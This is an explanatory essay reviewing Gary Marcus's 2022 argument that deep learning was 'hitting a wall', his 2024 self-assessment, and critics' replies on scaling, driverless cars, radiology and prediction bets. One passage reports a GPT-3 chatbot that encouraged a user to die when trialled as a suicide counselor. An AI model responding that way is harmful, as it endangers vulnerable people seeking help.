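# Gary Marcus's 2024 Retrospective on "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

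## What the 2022 essay argued

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. On 10 March 2024 he published a post titled *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. In it, he reviewed his 2022 essay point by point and judged it "right on the money".

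The magazine Nautilus dates *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* to 10 March 2022, though Marcus gives 20 March in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* (2023). The essay was more guarded than its title, which suggests that progress was about to stop. Marcus argued that enlarging existing systems would not be enough to reach general intelligence, that certain kinds of error would persist, and that the remedy would probably include an older style of AI built on symbols.

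### Neural networks, symbols and scaling

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network consists of many simple equations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training gradually changes these until the outputs fit the examples. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Jacob Browning, a philosopher of AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, use chairs to explain the idea. A trained network places pictures of chairs close together in an internal space and classifies a new object by how near it falls to that cluster, without anyone writing down a rule for what a chair is.

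A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. In March 2022 the best known was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters; ChatGPT was released eight months later. An LLM produces a likely continuation of a text, which can be false. When a model presents a falsehood as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) gives an example from Google's dialogue model of the same name. In a draft reply about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the model added that she had inspired the painter Miró, but he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, before her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

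Symbol manipulation is the older approach, and nearly all ordinary software still runs on it. Marcus illustrates it with the equation x = y + 2. Given y = 12, a program binds y to 12, applies the operation and gets 14. The procedure works just as well for numbers the program has never processed, because it depends on the form of the equation and not on similarity to past cases. Marcus holds that neural networks lack this guarantee. In Hoffmann's interview *Not on the Best Path*, he describes a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy their input, using only even numbers written in binary. They copied new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to output a final 1.

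The other piece of background is the scaling law. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI and measured the loss of each, a score for how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in ten, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Averaged over a great deal of text, and with enough training data, the loss L followed a simple formula in the number of parameters N:

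$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}, \quad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

For the largest model they trained, with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30. Using ten times as many parameters multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$, lowering it to 1.93. The typical probability assigned to the correct token then rises from about one in ten to about one in seven. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. Similar formulas hold for data and computing power.

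So the law implies diminishing returns from the start. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that each doubling of model or dataset size lowers the loss by only a few percent. People were excited in 2020 because the improvement was so regular. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening within the range they tested, though they noted that it must do so eventually, since loss cannot fall below zero.

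A lower loss does not necessarily bring a proportional gain in understanding. The loss is an average over every token, and many tokens depend on spelling, grammar or stock phrases. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues concede that the training objective only approximates any particular goal, because the model learns to predict everything in the text, not just the parts people care about. Training text also contains errors and abuse, and predicting those well lowers the loss too. Understanding may still grow as loss falls, since some words are hard to predict without grasping what a passage is about. But the loss curve alone cannot show how much understanding has improved, so the abilities have to be tested directly.

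### The argument

Marcus opened with a failed forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. By 2022, Marcus wrote, deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. He concluded that it suits tasks where the stakes are low and a rough answer will do. His iPhone had found an old photograph of a rabbit that he had never labeled, and he could tolerate it missing one now and then. Such mistakes are not acceptable in a car or a medical scanner. He saw the danger in outliers, cases unlike anything in the training data. His example was a Tesla in "Full Self Driving" mode that failed to recognize a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road, so the driver had to take over.

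He found the same weakness in language models. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave GPT-3 a story to continue, in which a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and smells nothing. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added: "You are now dead." The continuation is fluent and probably typical of stories in which somebody sniffs a suspicious drink, but it ignores the fact that grape juice is harmless. An example like this shows that a failure occurs, but not how often or why. The blogger Scott Alexander later wrote in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that he had put Marcus's GPT-3 questions to a five-year-old, who did only a little better than the model.

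Marcus gave three reasons to doubt that more data and bigger models would fix such errors. First, he argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so the measures that had improved were the wrong ones. Second, he argued that the scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, and compared them to Moore's law, the trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed. He was right about this, and researchers still have no agreed explanation for the pattern. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power law as an open question. Third, he suggested that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", perhaps nearing a point of diminishing returns.

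Marcus thought the way forward was a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation, now usually called neurosymbolic AI. He gave four reasons. Much human knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form, and it would be foolhardy to make a machine relearn all of it from scratch. Deep learning on its own still struggled with arithmetic. Symbols were still better for tasks such as reasoning through complex scenarios, representing how parts make up wholes, querying large databases and formally verifying that a system does what it should. Finally, neural networks are black boxes, so when one gives a wrong answer, its developers can often do nothing but add more data. Marcus did not want to go back to symbols alone, which he admitted had done poorly at recognizing images and speech. His examples to follow were AlphaGo, which combines a neural network with a symbolic search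 through possible moves, and AlphaFold2, a protein-structure system that the two sides would later argue over.

Browning and LeCun replied that this misplaces the disagreement. Everyone in deep learning, they wrote, agrees that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. The dispute is over whether engineers have to build the ability in or whether a network can learn it from examples, as a child learns long multiplication. They also pointed out that critics had declared neural networks stuck before, in the 1960s because they could not solve non-linear functions, and later because they were hard to train, data was scarce and examples had to be labeled by hand. Researchers overcame each of these obstacles. That record is a good reason to distrust predictions of a wall, but it is little help in judging whether scale alone would overcome this one, and Browning and LeCun themselves wrote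 that scaling up would not be enough for human-like intelligence. They also attributed to Marcus the view that deep learning was "incapable of further progress", which his title suggests more than his text does.

### The evidence he cited

Marcus based his claim about scaling limits mainly on two technical papers. The first, by Rae and colleagues, described Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Marcus cited it for the statement that scaling "starts to falter" on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with smaller models, of up to 7.1 billion parameters, that they had trained on the same data, which isolates the effect of size. Of 152 tasks, 79 improved by more than a quarter with scale and only 16 showed no gain, so the results don't show a general stall.

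Marcus read the paper correctly on reasoning, though. Mathematics and logic gained much less than other subjects, and on a few tests, including high-school mathematics, the biggest model did worse than smaller ones. Rae and colleagues thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs on some mathematical and logical tasks. Gains in common sense were also modest, but partly because the smaller models already did fairly well. The toxicity results were mixed. Larger models answered toxic prompts with more toxic text, up to a plateau at around 7 billion parameters, but unprompted toxicity did not rise with size, and larger models were better at recognizing toxic comments. The truthfulness results contradict him. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose with model size, and Gopher was the first model to do clearly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version.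 Marcus would have had firmer support from older model families such as GPT-3, in which larger models had appeared less truthful.

Marcus summarized the second paper, on LaMDA, as showing that bigger models become more fluent "but no more trustworthy", which is too strong. Thoppilan and colleagues compared versions with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters on conversation quality, safety and groundedness (the share of factual responses that an authoritative source supports). Size alone improved both quality and groundedness. It did little for safety, which they had expected because the training text contains both safe and unsafe examples. The larger gains came from fine-tuning (further training on examples that people had labeled) and from giving the model access to a search system, a calculator and a translator. With these additions, groundedness reached 73.2%, still well short of people who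 had the same tools. The paper is good evidence for Marcus's broader point that scaling alone was an inefficient route to reliability.

For arithmetic, he cited Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They counted how often each number appears in a model's training text and found that the model calculated better with common numbers. After seeing two worked examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered 36% of multiplication questions correctly, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of numbers than on the rarest tenth. A system that had learned the rule for multiplying should show almost no such gap. On addition, GPT-J scored 88%, with a gap of 17 points. It converted decades into years, which only requires writing a zero after the number, with 100% accuracy and no gap, so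 it may have learned at least one rule. The study is limited evidence for a claim about deep learning in general. Razeghi and colleagues disclaimed any causal conclusion, and they tested nothing larger than GPT-J because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data.

Marcus's last example, which he called a wake-up call, was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon each time, so a player cannot memorize the map. He wrote that a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries "by a score of 3 to 1". The organizers' report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), confirms the result. Symbolic programs took the top three places, and the best had nearly three times the median score of the best neural entry. But that "neural" entry was itself a hybrid in which hand-written rules chose what to do next and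 a neural network handled only the fighting. The result fits poorly with the essay's conclusion, because a purely symbolic program beat a hybrid of the kind Marcus recommends.

The result also doesn't show the "reasonably deep understanding" that Marcus thought the game demands. The winning team wrote its own knowledge of NetHack into the program as a list of priorities, including praying when faint with hunger but no more than once in 500 turns. Its median score of 5,300 was only just above a beginner's, while human runs that win the game average almost 7 million points. The contest was also a poor test of scaling, since one of the starter programs offered to the neural teams needed less than a day's training on a single graphics card. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) ran a better test in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*. They trained stronger neural players on a large set of games played by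 the winning symbolic program and found that scaling alone still did not close the gap, which favors Marcus on this narrow question.

### The ridicule of spring 2022

On 6 April 2022, less than four weeks after the essay appeared, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions, as Kahn reported in *Move over, Photoshop* (2022). Its pictures, such as an astronaut riding a horse, were far better than most people expected, and supporters of deep learning used them to mock the essay, according to TechTalks' *DALL-E 2, the future of AI research, and OpenAI's business model* (2022). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, posted an image that DALL-E 2 had made from the essay's title. LeCun joined in on Facebook on 7 May, and Marcus's *The most underreported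 and important story in AI right now* (2025) quotes him as writing that AI was not hitting a wall, and neither were cars with AI driving assistance.

Marcus answered at the time, with some justification, that the DALL-E 2 paper supported him. The paper listed difficulty with complex scenes and written text among the system's limitations, and Brockman's picture had garbled the words of the title. But DALL-E 2 was a large and visible advance, and it came within a month of an essay whose headline said deep learning was hitting a wall. The mockery was a fair response to the headline, but it largely missed the essay's argument, which was about reliability and understanding. In the 2024 post, Marcus calls the essay his "most infamous article" and says that hundreds of people on Twitter loved it and thousands hated it, though he suspects few had read past the title.

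## How Marcus graded himself in 2024

Marcus opened the report card by conceding that progress since 2022 had been "obvious and immense", citing GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, OpenAI's video generator Sora and how quickly consumers had adopted such products. He then set this progress aside because the original essay "was about obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling wouldn't be enough". On that reading, a much better model counts against him only if it removes one of the obstacles. The reading fits the essay's text, but it leaves the title almost entirely out of the grading.

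### The entries

Marcus gave a verdict on each of 21 claims, roughly in the essay's order, and marked none of them false. Twelve verdicts are "still true", some of them qualified, and four are "pending/still true". The other five are looser, such as "still early days".

Marcus began with radiology, writing that deep learning had still not replaced a single radiologist and that people and machines complement each other's strengths. He wrote that AI was also still nowhere near Rosey, the robot housekeeper of *The Jetsons*, who understands all sorts of requests and carries them out safely. He was more tentative about Optimus, the humanoid robot that Elon Musk had said would one day be a bigger business than cars, but he saw no large market for household humanoids in the near term.

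Marcus repeated that machines were a long way from genuinely understanding language, though he acknowledged that some people see a superficial understanding in them. Hinton had said in 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything. Marcus thought his doubts about that had held up so far, but he called the question "arguably still open".

Marcus was firmest that deep-learning systems still made stupid mistakes and that language models still fabricated authoritative-sounding nonsense. He conceded that ordinary users now saw toxic language less often, but said a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) could easily produce it. The original essay had also described a GPT-3 chatbot that encouraged a user to die when it was tried out as a suicide counselor. Marcus thought this was probably still a danger, especially with open-source bots that had weaker safeguards,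 and noted at least one death linked to a chatbot.

Marcus wrote that scaling had "undeniably helped" but had solved none of these problems. He repeated that the scaling laws might not hold forever. Altman had predicted computers that would think, read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years, and Marcus had replied in the original essay, "Maybe, but maybe not." He graded that reply "pending/still true", since no computer could do any of these things reliably. He gave the same grade to his warning about investment in driverless cars and to his hopes for hybrid AI, where he cited DeepMind's new geometry program, AlphaGeometry.

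His last entry was that scaling might not solve the problems he had listed, a claim he considered implicit in the whole essay. In support, he cited Bill Gates, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, LeCun and Altman, who he said had all recognized that a plateau might be coming. This support is weaker than it looks, partly because LeCun had not changed his mind. He and Browning had already written in 2022 that scaling up would not be enough. In a comment under another post, Marcus explained that Altman had made a remark about plateaus and admitted that nobody knew how GPT-5 would turn out. Marcus called this a big change but added that Altman was "not really full Gary Marcus". The essay had also suggested two years earlier that deep learning might already be reaching its limits, whereas a plateau that "might be coming" in 2024 had not yet arrived.

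Marcus concluded that the field still needed a paradigm shift, and that LLMs alone looked less and less like the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He did not say AGI was impossible. He said he would change little in the essay except to update the examples and "slightly" soften the title, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all. Two months later, Musk reposted a meme by the AI researcher Joscha Bach that mocked the essay. Marcus replied with a link to the report card and wrote that what he had told Bach in 2022 still held "100%" and that reliability was "still a dream".

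### Whether the claims could fail

| Claim in the 2022 essay | Marcus's grade in 2024 | How testable it was |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning has not replaced a single radiologist | Still true | Fairly: employment figures give a rough check |
| Machines are a long way from genuinely understanding language | Still true, with a qualification | Hardly: no distance, and no test of "genuinely" |
| Deep-learning systems frequently make stupid errors | Still true | Partly: it needs an agreed error rate |
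| Scaling laws might not hold forever | Still true | No: it stays true however long they hold |
| Computers will soon read legal documents and give medical advice: "Maybe, but maybe not" | Pending/still true | No: it fits every outcome |
| If scaling doesn't bring safe driverless cars, the investment could be wasted | Pending/still true, "no commercial rollout" | Hardly, but the remark about a rollout is easy to check |
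| Deep learning is a tiny part of what trustworthy AI needs | Conjecture still open | Only once trustworthy AI exists |

Much of this vagueness is normal in a magazine essay, but it becomes a problem when Marcus grades the essay as a list of forecasts. He deserves no credit for "Maybe, but maybe not", because it cannot turn out wrong. Other entries are opinions, such as the complaint that few fields have been more filled with hype.

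The claims about fabrication and stupid errors are different, because Marcus would clearly have been wrong if OpenAI or Google had built a model by 2024 that rarely made things up. Neither did, so he deserves the credit, however much those problems have eased since then.

The omissions matter more than the vague entries. Marcus did not grade the sentence in Nautilus about scaling limits and diminishing returns, which best supports the essay's title and was the one later events were most likely to contradict. GPT-4 came out a year later, and a reader objected that it was a significant advance over GPT-3. The sentence is hedged ("may", "perhaps"), so it could hardly be proved wrong outright, but "premature" would have been a fair grade in March 2024. Marcus has not disowned the sentence. When an interviewer for Communications of the ACM remarked that several people in the field now saw diminishing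 returns, he answered that he had coined the phrase in the 2022 essay.

He also skipped the NetHack contest and the claim about arithmetic. These were among the essay's most concrete evidence, and anyone could have tested newer models on both. Leaving out NetHack probably hurt his case, since the 2023 follow-up by Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus had supported him on scaling. He left out his summaries of the Gopher and LaMDA papers too.

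### Driverless cars

The essay warned that tens of billions of dollars could be lost if scaling did not lead to safe autonomous driving. In his 2024 entry on driverless cars, Marcus raised the sum to over $100 billion and wrote "still no commercial rollout, testing still limited". He added that several companies had failed or declined.

There had been a small commercial rollout. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public in October 2020 (Waymo, 2020). By May 2023, according to Waymo's timeline, people could take paid driverless rides across 180 square miles of the Phoenix area. That August, California's utilities regulator allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco (CPUC, 2023). Waymo reported more than 700,000 trips in 2023 through the end of November (Waymo, 2023).

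Marcus may have meant a rollout on the scale that investors had been promised. He was certainly following the industry, and he thought its prospects were poor. Rubin's *AI Reading List* includes several posts Marcus wrote in October and November 2023. In one he asked whether Cruise could be the Theranos of AI, and in another whether driverless cars might be "at the end of the road". But it was inaccurate to say there was "no commercial rollout" when there was a limited one.

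The service has since grown about tenfold. CFi.CN's *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026), a Chinese financial news report of 3 December, gives about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026. Waymo reached 500,000 in March 2026, when it operated in 10 markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In September it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). CFi.CN now counts 15. Waymo had hoped for more growth, saying in its *2025 Year in Review* (2025) that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

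Marcus's deeper worry in the essay was safety: he thought deep learning was not good enough where an error could kill someone. In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. These are the company's own comparisons, but the gap is wide and goes against Marcus's view.

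People still help the cars, however. Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars in California 161,824 times from July to September 2026, about four times for every 100 rides, according to the regulator's figures cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The company also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

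How Waymo's success affects Marcus's argument depends on whether Waymo relied on scaling. In the essay, Marcus claimed that the industry had "largely banked on scaling" instead of building better reasoning. If Waymo did the same, then scaling has produced a working driverless taxi service. If Waymo was an exception, we learn little about scaling from its success, and the warning applied to its competitors. The word "largely" allows either reading, which makes the warning hard to grade. Marcus has since made a more precise forecast, listed on the prediction-market page *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. He expects that in 2029 driverless taxis will be common but available in fewer than half of the world's cities of 100,000 people or more. That forecast could prove false, and in making it Marcus assumes the rollout that he denied in 2024.

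### Radiologists

Marcus has fared much better on radiology. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and there is a serious shortage of them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology jobs will grow a further 5% from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have made the shortage worse. He partly retreated in 2025, saying he had been speaking only about image analysis and that radiologists would work with AI in the future. His later position is close to the essay's remark about complementary strengths.

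However, employment is only an indirect measure of whether deep learning now does the job better than radiologists, as Hinton had predicted. An aging population needs more scans, so the number of radiologists could rise even if AI made each of them much faster. Evidence from the clinic suggests the tools are still awkward to use. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), the radiologist Andrew Moriarity compares them to early self-driving cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car. He expects the technology to work well eventually, but thinks healthcare AI is "much closer to 2010" than to 2026.

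### Habryka's critique

The report card drew few direct replies. Two readers' comments under it are both on Marcus's side, and one turns Altman's old joke around: "For a mediocre deep learning skeptic, you sure are right a lot." Outsiders have looked harder at the rest of his record, starting with seven predictions for 2024 that he tweeted on the same day as the report card. Marcus (2025), in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible asterisk for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but not yet released. (A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before answering.)

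Marcus then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, to critique his score of 7 out of 7. Habryka wrote out the opposite of each prediction and asked which version fitted 2024 better. For example, Marcus had predicted 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4, so the opposite was fewer than 7 or more than 10. Habryka counted more than 20 such models from over 10 companies, using a list of models by computing power from the research group Epoch AI, and gave the prediction 0.35 points.

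Habryka gave Marcus full marks for predicting a price war and for predicting that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations. He gave 0.8 for "very little moat", meaning that no company would have lasting protection from competitors, and 0.1 for modest profits split among 7 to 10 companies, because the chip maker Nvidia was earning enormous sums. He gave nothing for "modest lasting corporate adoption", since companies were taking up AI faster than almost any earlier technology. "No massive advance" also got nothing, because Habryka thought the new reasoning models were the biggest advance in years. The total was 3.25 out of 7, though he said 4 would also be defensible.

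Marcus called this uncharitable and accused Habryka of motivated reasoning. His best point was about GPT-5. His full prediction was "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)", and he said he had taken a risk by naming a specific test when almost everyone thought GPT-5 was imminent. Prediction markets partly support him. In January 2024, one gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would appear before 2025, and it did not. But the main prediction was "no massive advance", and whether a model counts as GPT-5 depends on what OpenAI calls it. Marcus also objected that pilot projects are not adoption, and that Habryka had invented his own definition of profits. Both objections have some merit, because nobody could tell at the end of 2024 which uses would last, and the predictions were about the companies selling AI models.

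Comparing each claim with its opposite also works well on the report card. The opposite of "scaling laws might not hold forever" is that they certainly will, which not even Kaplan and colleagues believed. The opposite of "a long way from" understanding language is "close to" it, and in 2024 people could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about which was right. The opposite of "still no commercial rollout" is that a rollout had begun, which fits the facts better.

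### The Goldblatt dataset

In March 2026, David Goldblatt published a much larger audit, *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026). He extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, and had language models score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. The dataset excludes the 2022 essay, which appeared earlier and in a magazine. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was more right than wrong where the evidence could be checked, and that his best claims were specific and technical.

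Goldblatt explained the method in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. Anthropic's Claude did the main scoring using its own judgment, with no published table of evidence for each verdict. As a more cautious cross-check, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with AI companies' documentation. The two sets of results differed on borderline cases but matched on the clearest clusters, including claims about security vulnerabilities and predictions that AI was a financial bubble. Readers noted that the audit counted Marcus's forecasts of a crash as wrong, though some thought it was too early to tell.

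No person had verified the verdicts. Goldblatt acknowledged that it was circular to have an LLM score claims about LLMs, said he had no clean answer, and invited people to spot-check the data. Another reader pointed out that company blogs are a poor place to confirm criticism of those companies. The same reader had once built a game in which an LLM judged moral debates, and said its verdicts felt like rolling dice.

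Even if every claim were scored correctly, combining the scores would still be a problem. One critic in the discussion argued that Marcus combines obvious claims, such as that LLMs make mistakes, with sweeping forecasts that nobody can test. Scoring every claim separately rewards this, because a correct remark about a chatbot's error counts as much as a forecast about the whole industry.

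## The critics' case that the named failures were fixed

Marcus's critics mainly argue that his examples of chatbot errors, even when accurate, can soon go out of date. In their account, he lists things a model gets wrong and treats them as signs of a missing ability, then lists new ones when the next model gets most of them right. If the failures keep disappearing in bigger models of the same kind, the critics say, they were never evidence of a barrier.

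### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Scott Alexander made the best-known version of this argument in *My Bet*, published in June 2022, three months after Marcus's essay. In January 2020 Marcus had published simple prompts that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, failed, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. In one prompt, somebody puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to the newest version of GPT-3, along with reworded versions in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked.

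One doubtful case was the prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which GPT-3 continued with "Spanish", going on to describe the speaker as a proud Latina. Alexander thought this was sensible because Americans don't tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he reworded the prompt to ask about the first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered "English".

He then tried six of the prompts Marcus and Davis had used against the original GPT-3 in 2020, and gave the new version 4.5 out of 6. In its answers, the person who drank the grape juice survived, and a host whose table was too wide for the doorway removed the table's legs. In the original model's answer, the host had sawn the door in half. The half mark was for the answer about a lawyer with stained trousers, who still went to court in a bathing suit, though GPT-3 now added that this was not normal attire.

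Alexander concluded that if people have some kind of intelligence that GPT models lack, Marcus's examples had not captured it, since each failure disappeared within a year or two. He did not claim to have refuted Marcus, and pointed out that somebody could fix every complaint about ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot, and still have nothing like a human mind.

Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that the prompts only illustrated six general weaknesses, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he thought nobody would seriously claim that a model had solved any of them. In his view, the newer systems had more data about how people string words together but still had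 no model of the world, so he and Davis could easily keep making them fail.

Davis also objected to the test itself, because Alexander had retried only questions that the old model got wrong and so could detect improvements but no new errors. If two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, with their mistakes scattered at random, the second will "fix" 70% of the first one's failures even though it is no better overall. When Davis went back to the full set of questions from 2020, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrected ones, but also some that had got worse. The same objection applies to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), which lists 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed and GPT-4 solved. By then, though, the improvement was no longer in doubt, as Marcus conceded in the report card.

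Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that steady improvement is no evidence of a barrier. GPT-2 had roughly 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 roughly 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. On those figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. If GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 40%, he saw no reason why some later model couldn't solve 100%.

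He also doubted that a model of the world is a separate ingredient that somebody has to add. He thought people start with messy pattern-matching and only sometimes build it up into logic. His example was the psychologist Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what color the bears there were. The man answered that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen.

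Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022) that he had called the failures "evidence (not proof)". That is fair, but most of the evidence was weak. A failure is a good reason to suspect a barrier if it survives a hundredfold increase in model size, and most of the failures on Marcus's 2020 lists disappeared with that increase.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed less about the near future than their tone suggests. Marcus offered to bet that, given a day with GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and perhaps do better than a ten-year-old. They disagreed more about AGI. Alexander gave a 40% chance that it would arrive without another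 paradigm shift, while Marcus was 90% confident that one would be needed. Marcus also thought it 80% likely that AGI would need symbol manipulation, and Alexander's figures imply at most 34%. Marcus accepted bets on both points, but they cannot be settled until AGI arrives.

### The image bet

Alexander did make one bet that reached its deadline, with a commenter called Vitor. It concerned compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the right relation to one another. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 would often put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought this problem was fundamental, because getting it right would take an internal model of the world. Marcus had made similar complaints about DALL-E 2, though he took no part in the bet.

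The terms were unusually clear. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts, such as an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct in every particular. The writer Gwern would settle disputes. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) records the scores along the way:

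| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Data-labeling firm Surge; Alexander had counted 3 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Alexander claimed victory too early, in September 2022, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, and had to withdraw the claim when Surge's evaluators disagreed. Forecasters on Metaculus were also too optimistic. In *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), they put the chance at 90%, but no model won the bet in 2023. Vitor conceded in 2025 but complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms and published each claim of victory without consulting him. Alexander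 apologized in *Open Thread 390*.

Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025) he called it stupid, because developers can train a model on any prompt that people have discussed in public. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had both arms and the bear had only two heads.

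However, training on known prompts cannot be the whole explanation. In the same post, Marcus reported that GPT-4o had correctly drawn a nightclub scene with a scientist holding a frisbee and a basketball resting on it, both in the colors he had asked for, though this was not one of the bet's prompts. GPT-4o failed on a prompt of Alexander's own, which described a fox in lipstick with a basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper with a specified headline, and on its shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

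Both men found that GPT-4o could draw simple combinations but failed on crowded ones. That fits Alexander's view that the limit is one of degree, and it counts against Vitor's belief that the simple cases already required something new. But it doesn't establish the mastery Alexander claimed in his opening sentence. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. His prediction is a better test than the original bet because nobody can train on the prompts in advance.

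### Todd's reply in 2025

By early 2025, Marcus was criticizing faults that newer models no longer had. In February he published *ChatGPT in Shambles*, in which he asked ChatGPT for a table of American states with their population and income. It left out more than half of them. When he pointed this out, it produced a longer list that omitted Alaska. It also miscounted the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces and at one point treated *h* as a vowel. Marcus asked whether AGI was really imminent if AI couldn't manage such tables.

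Marcus had said that he was using the unpaid version. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out that this was GPT-4o, which dated from May 2024 and was not a reasoning model. He put the questions to o1, a reasoning model available for $20 a month, and it made none of the mistakes. It correctly listed all 50 states with their population densities. Todd's vowel question used states instead of provinces, so he did not repeat that test exactly, but o1 got it right. He then described the earlier rounds, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, as a pattern that Marcus had failed to learn from.

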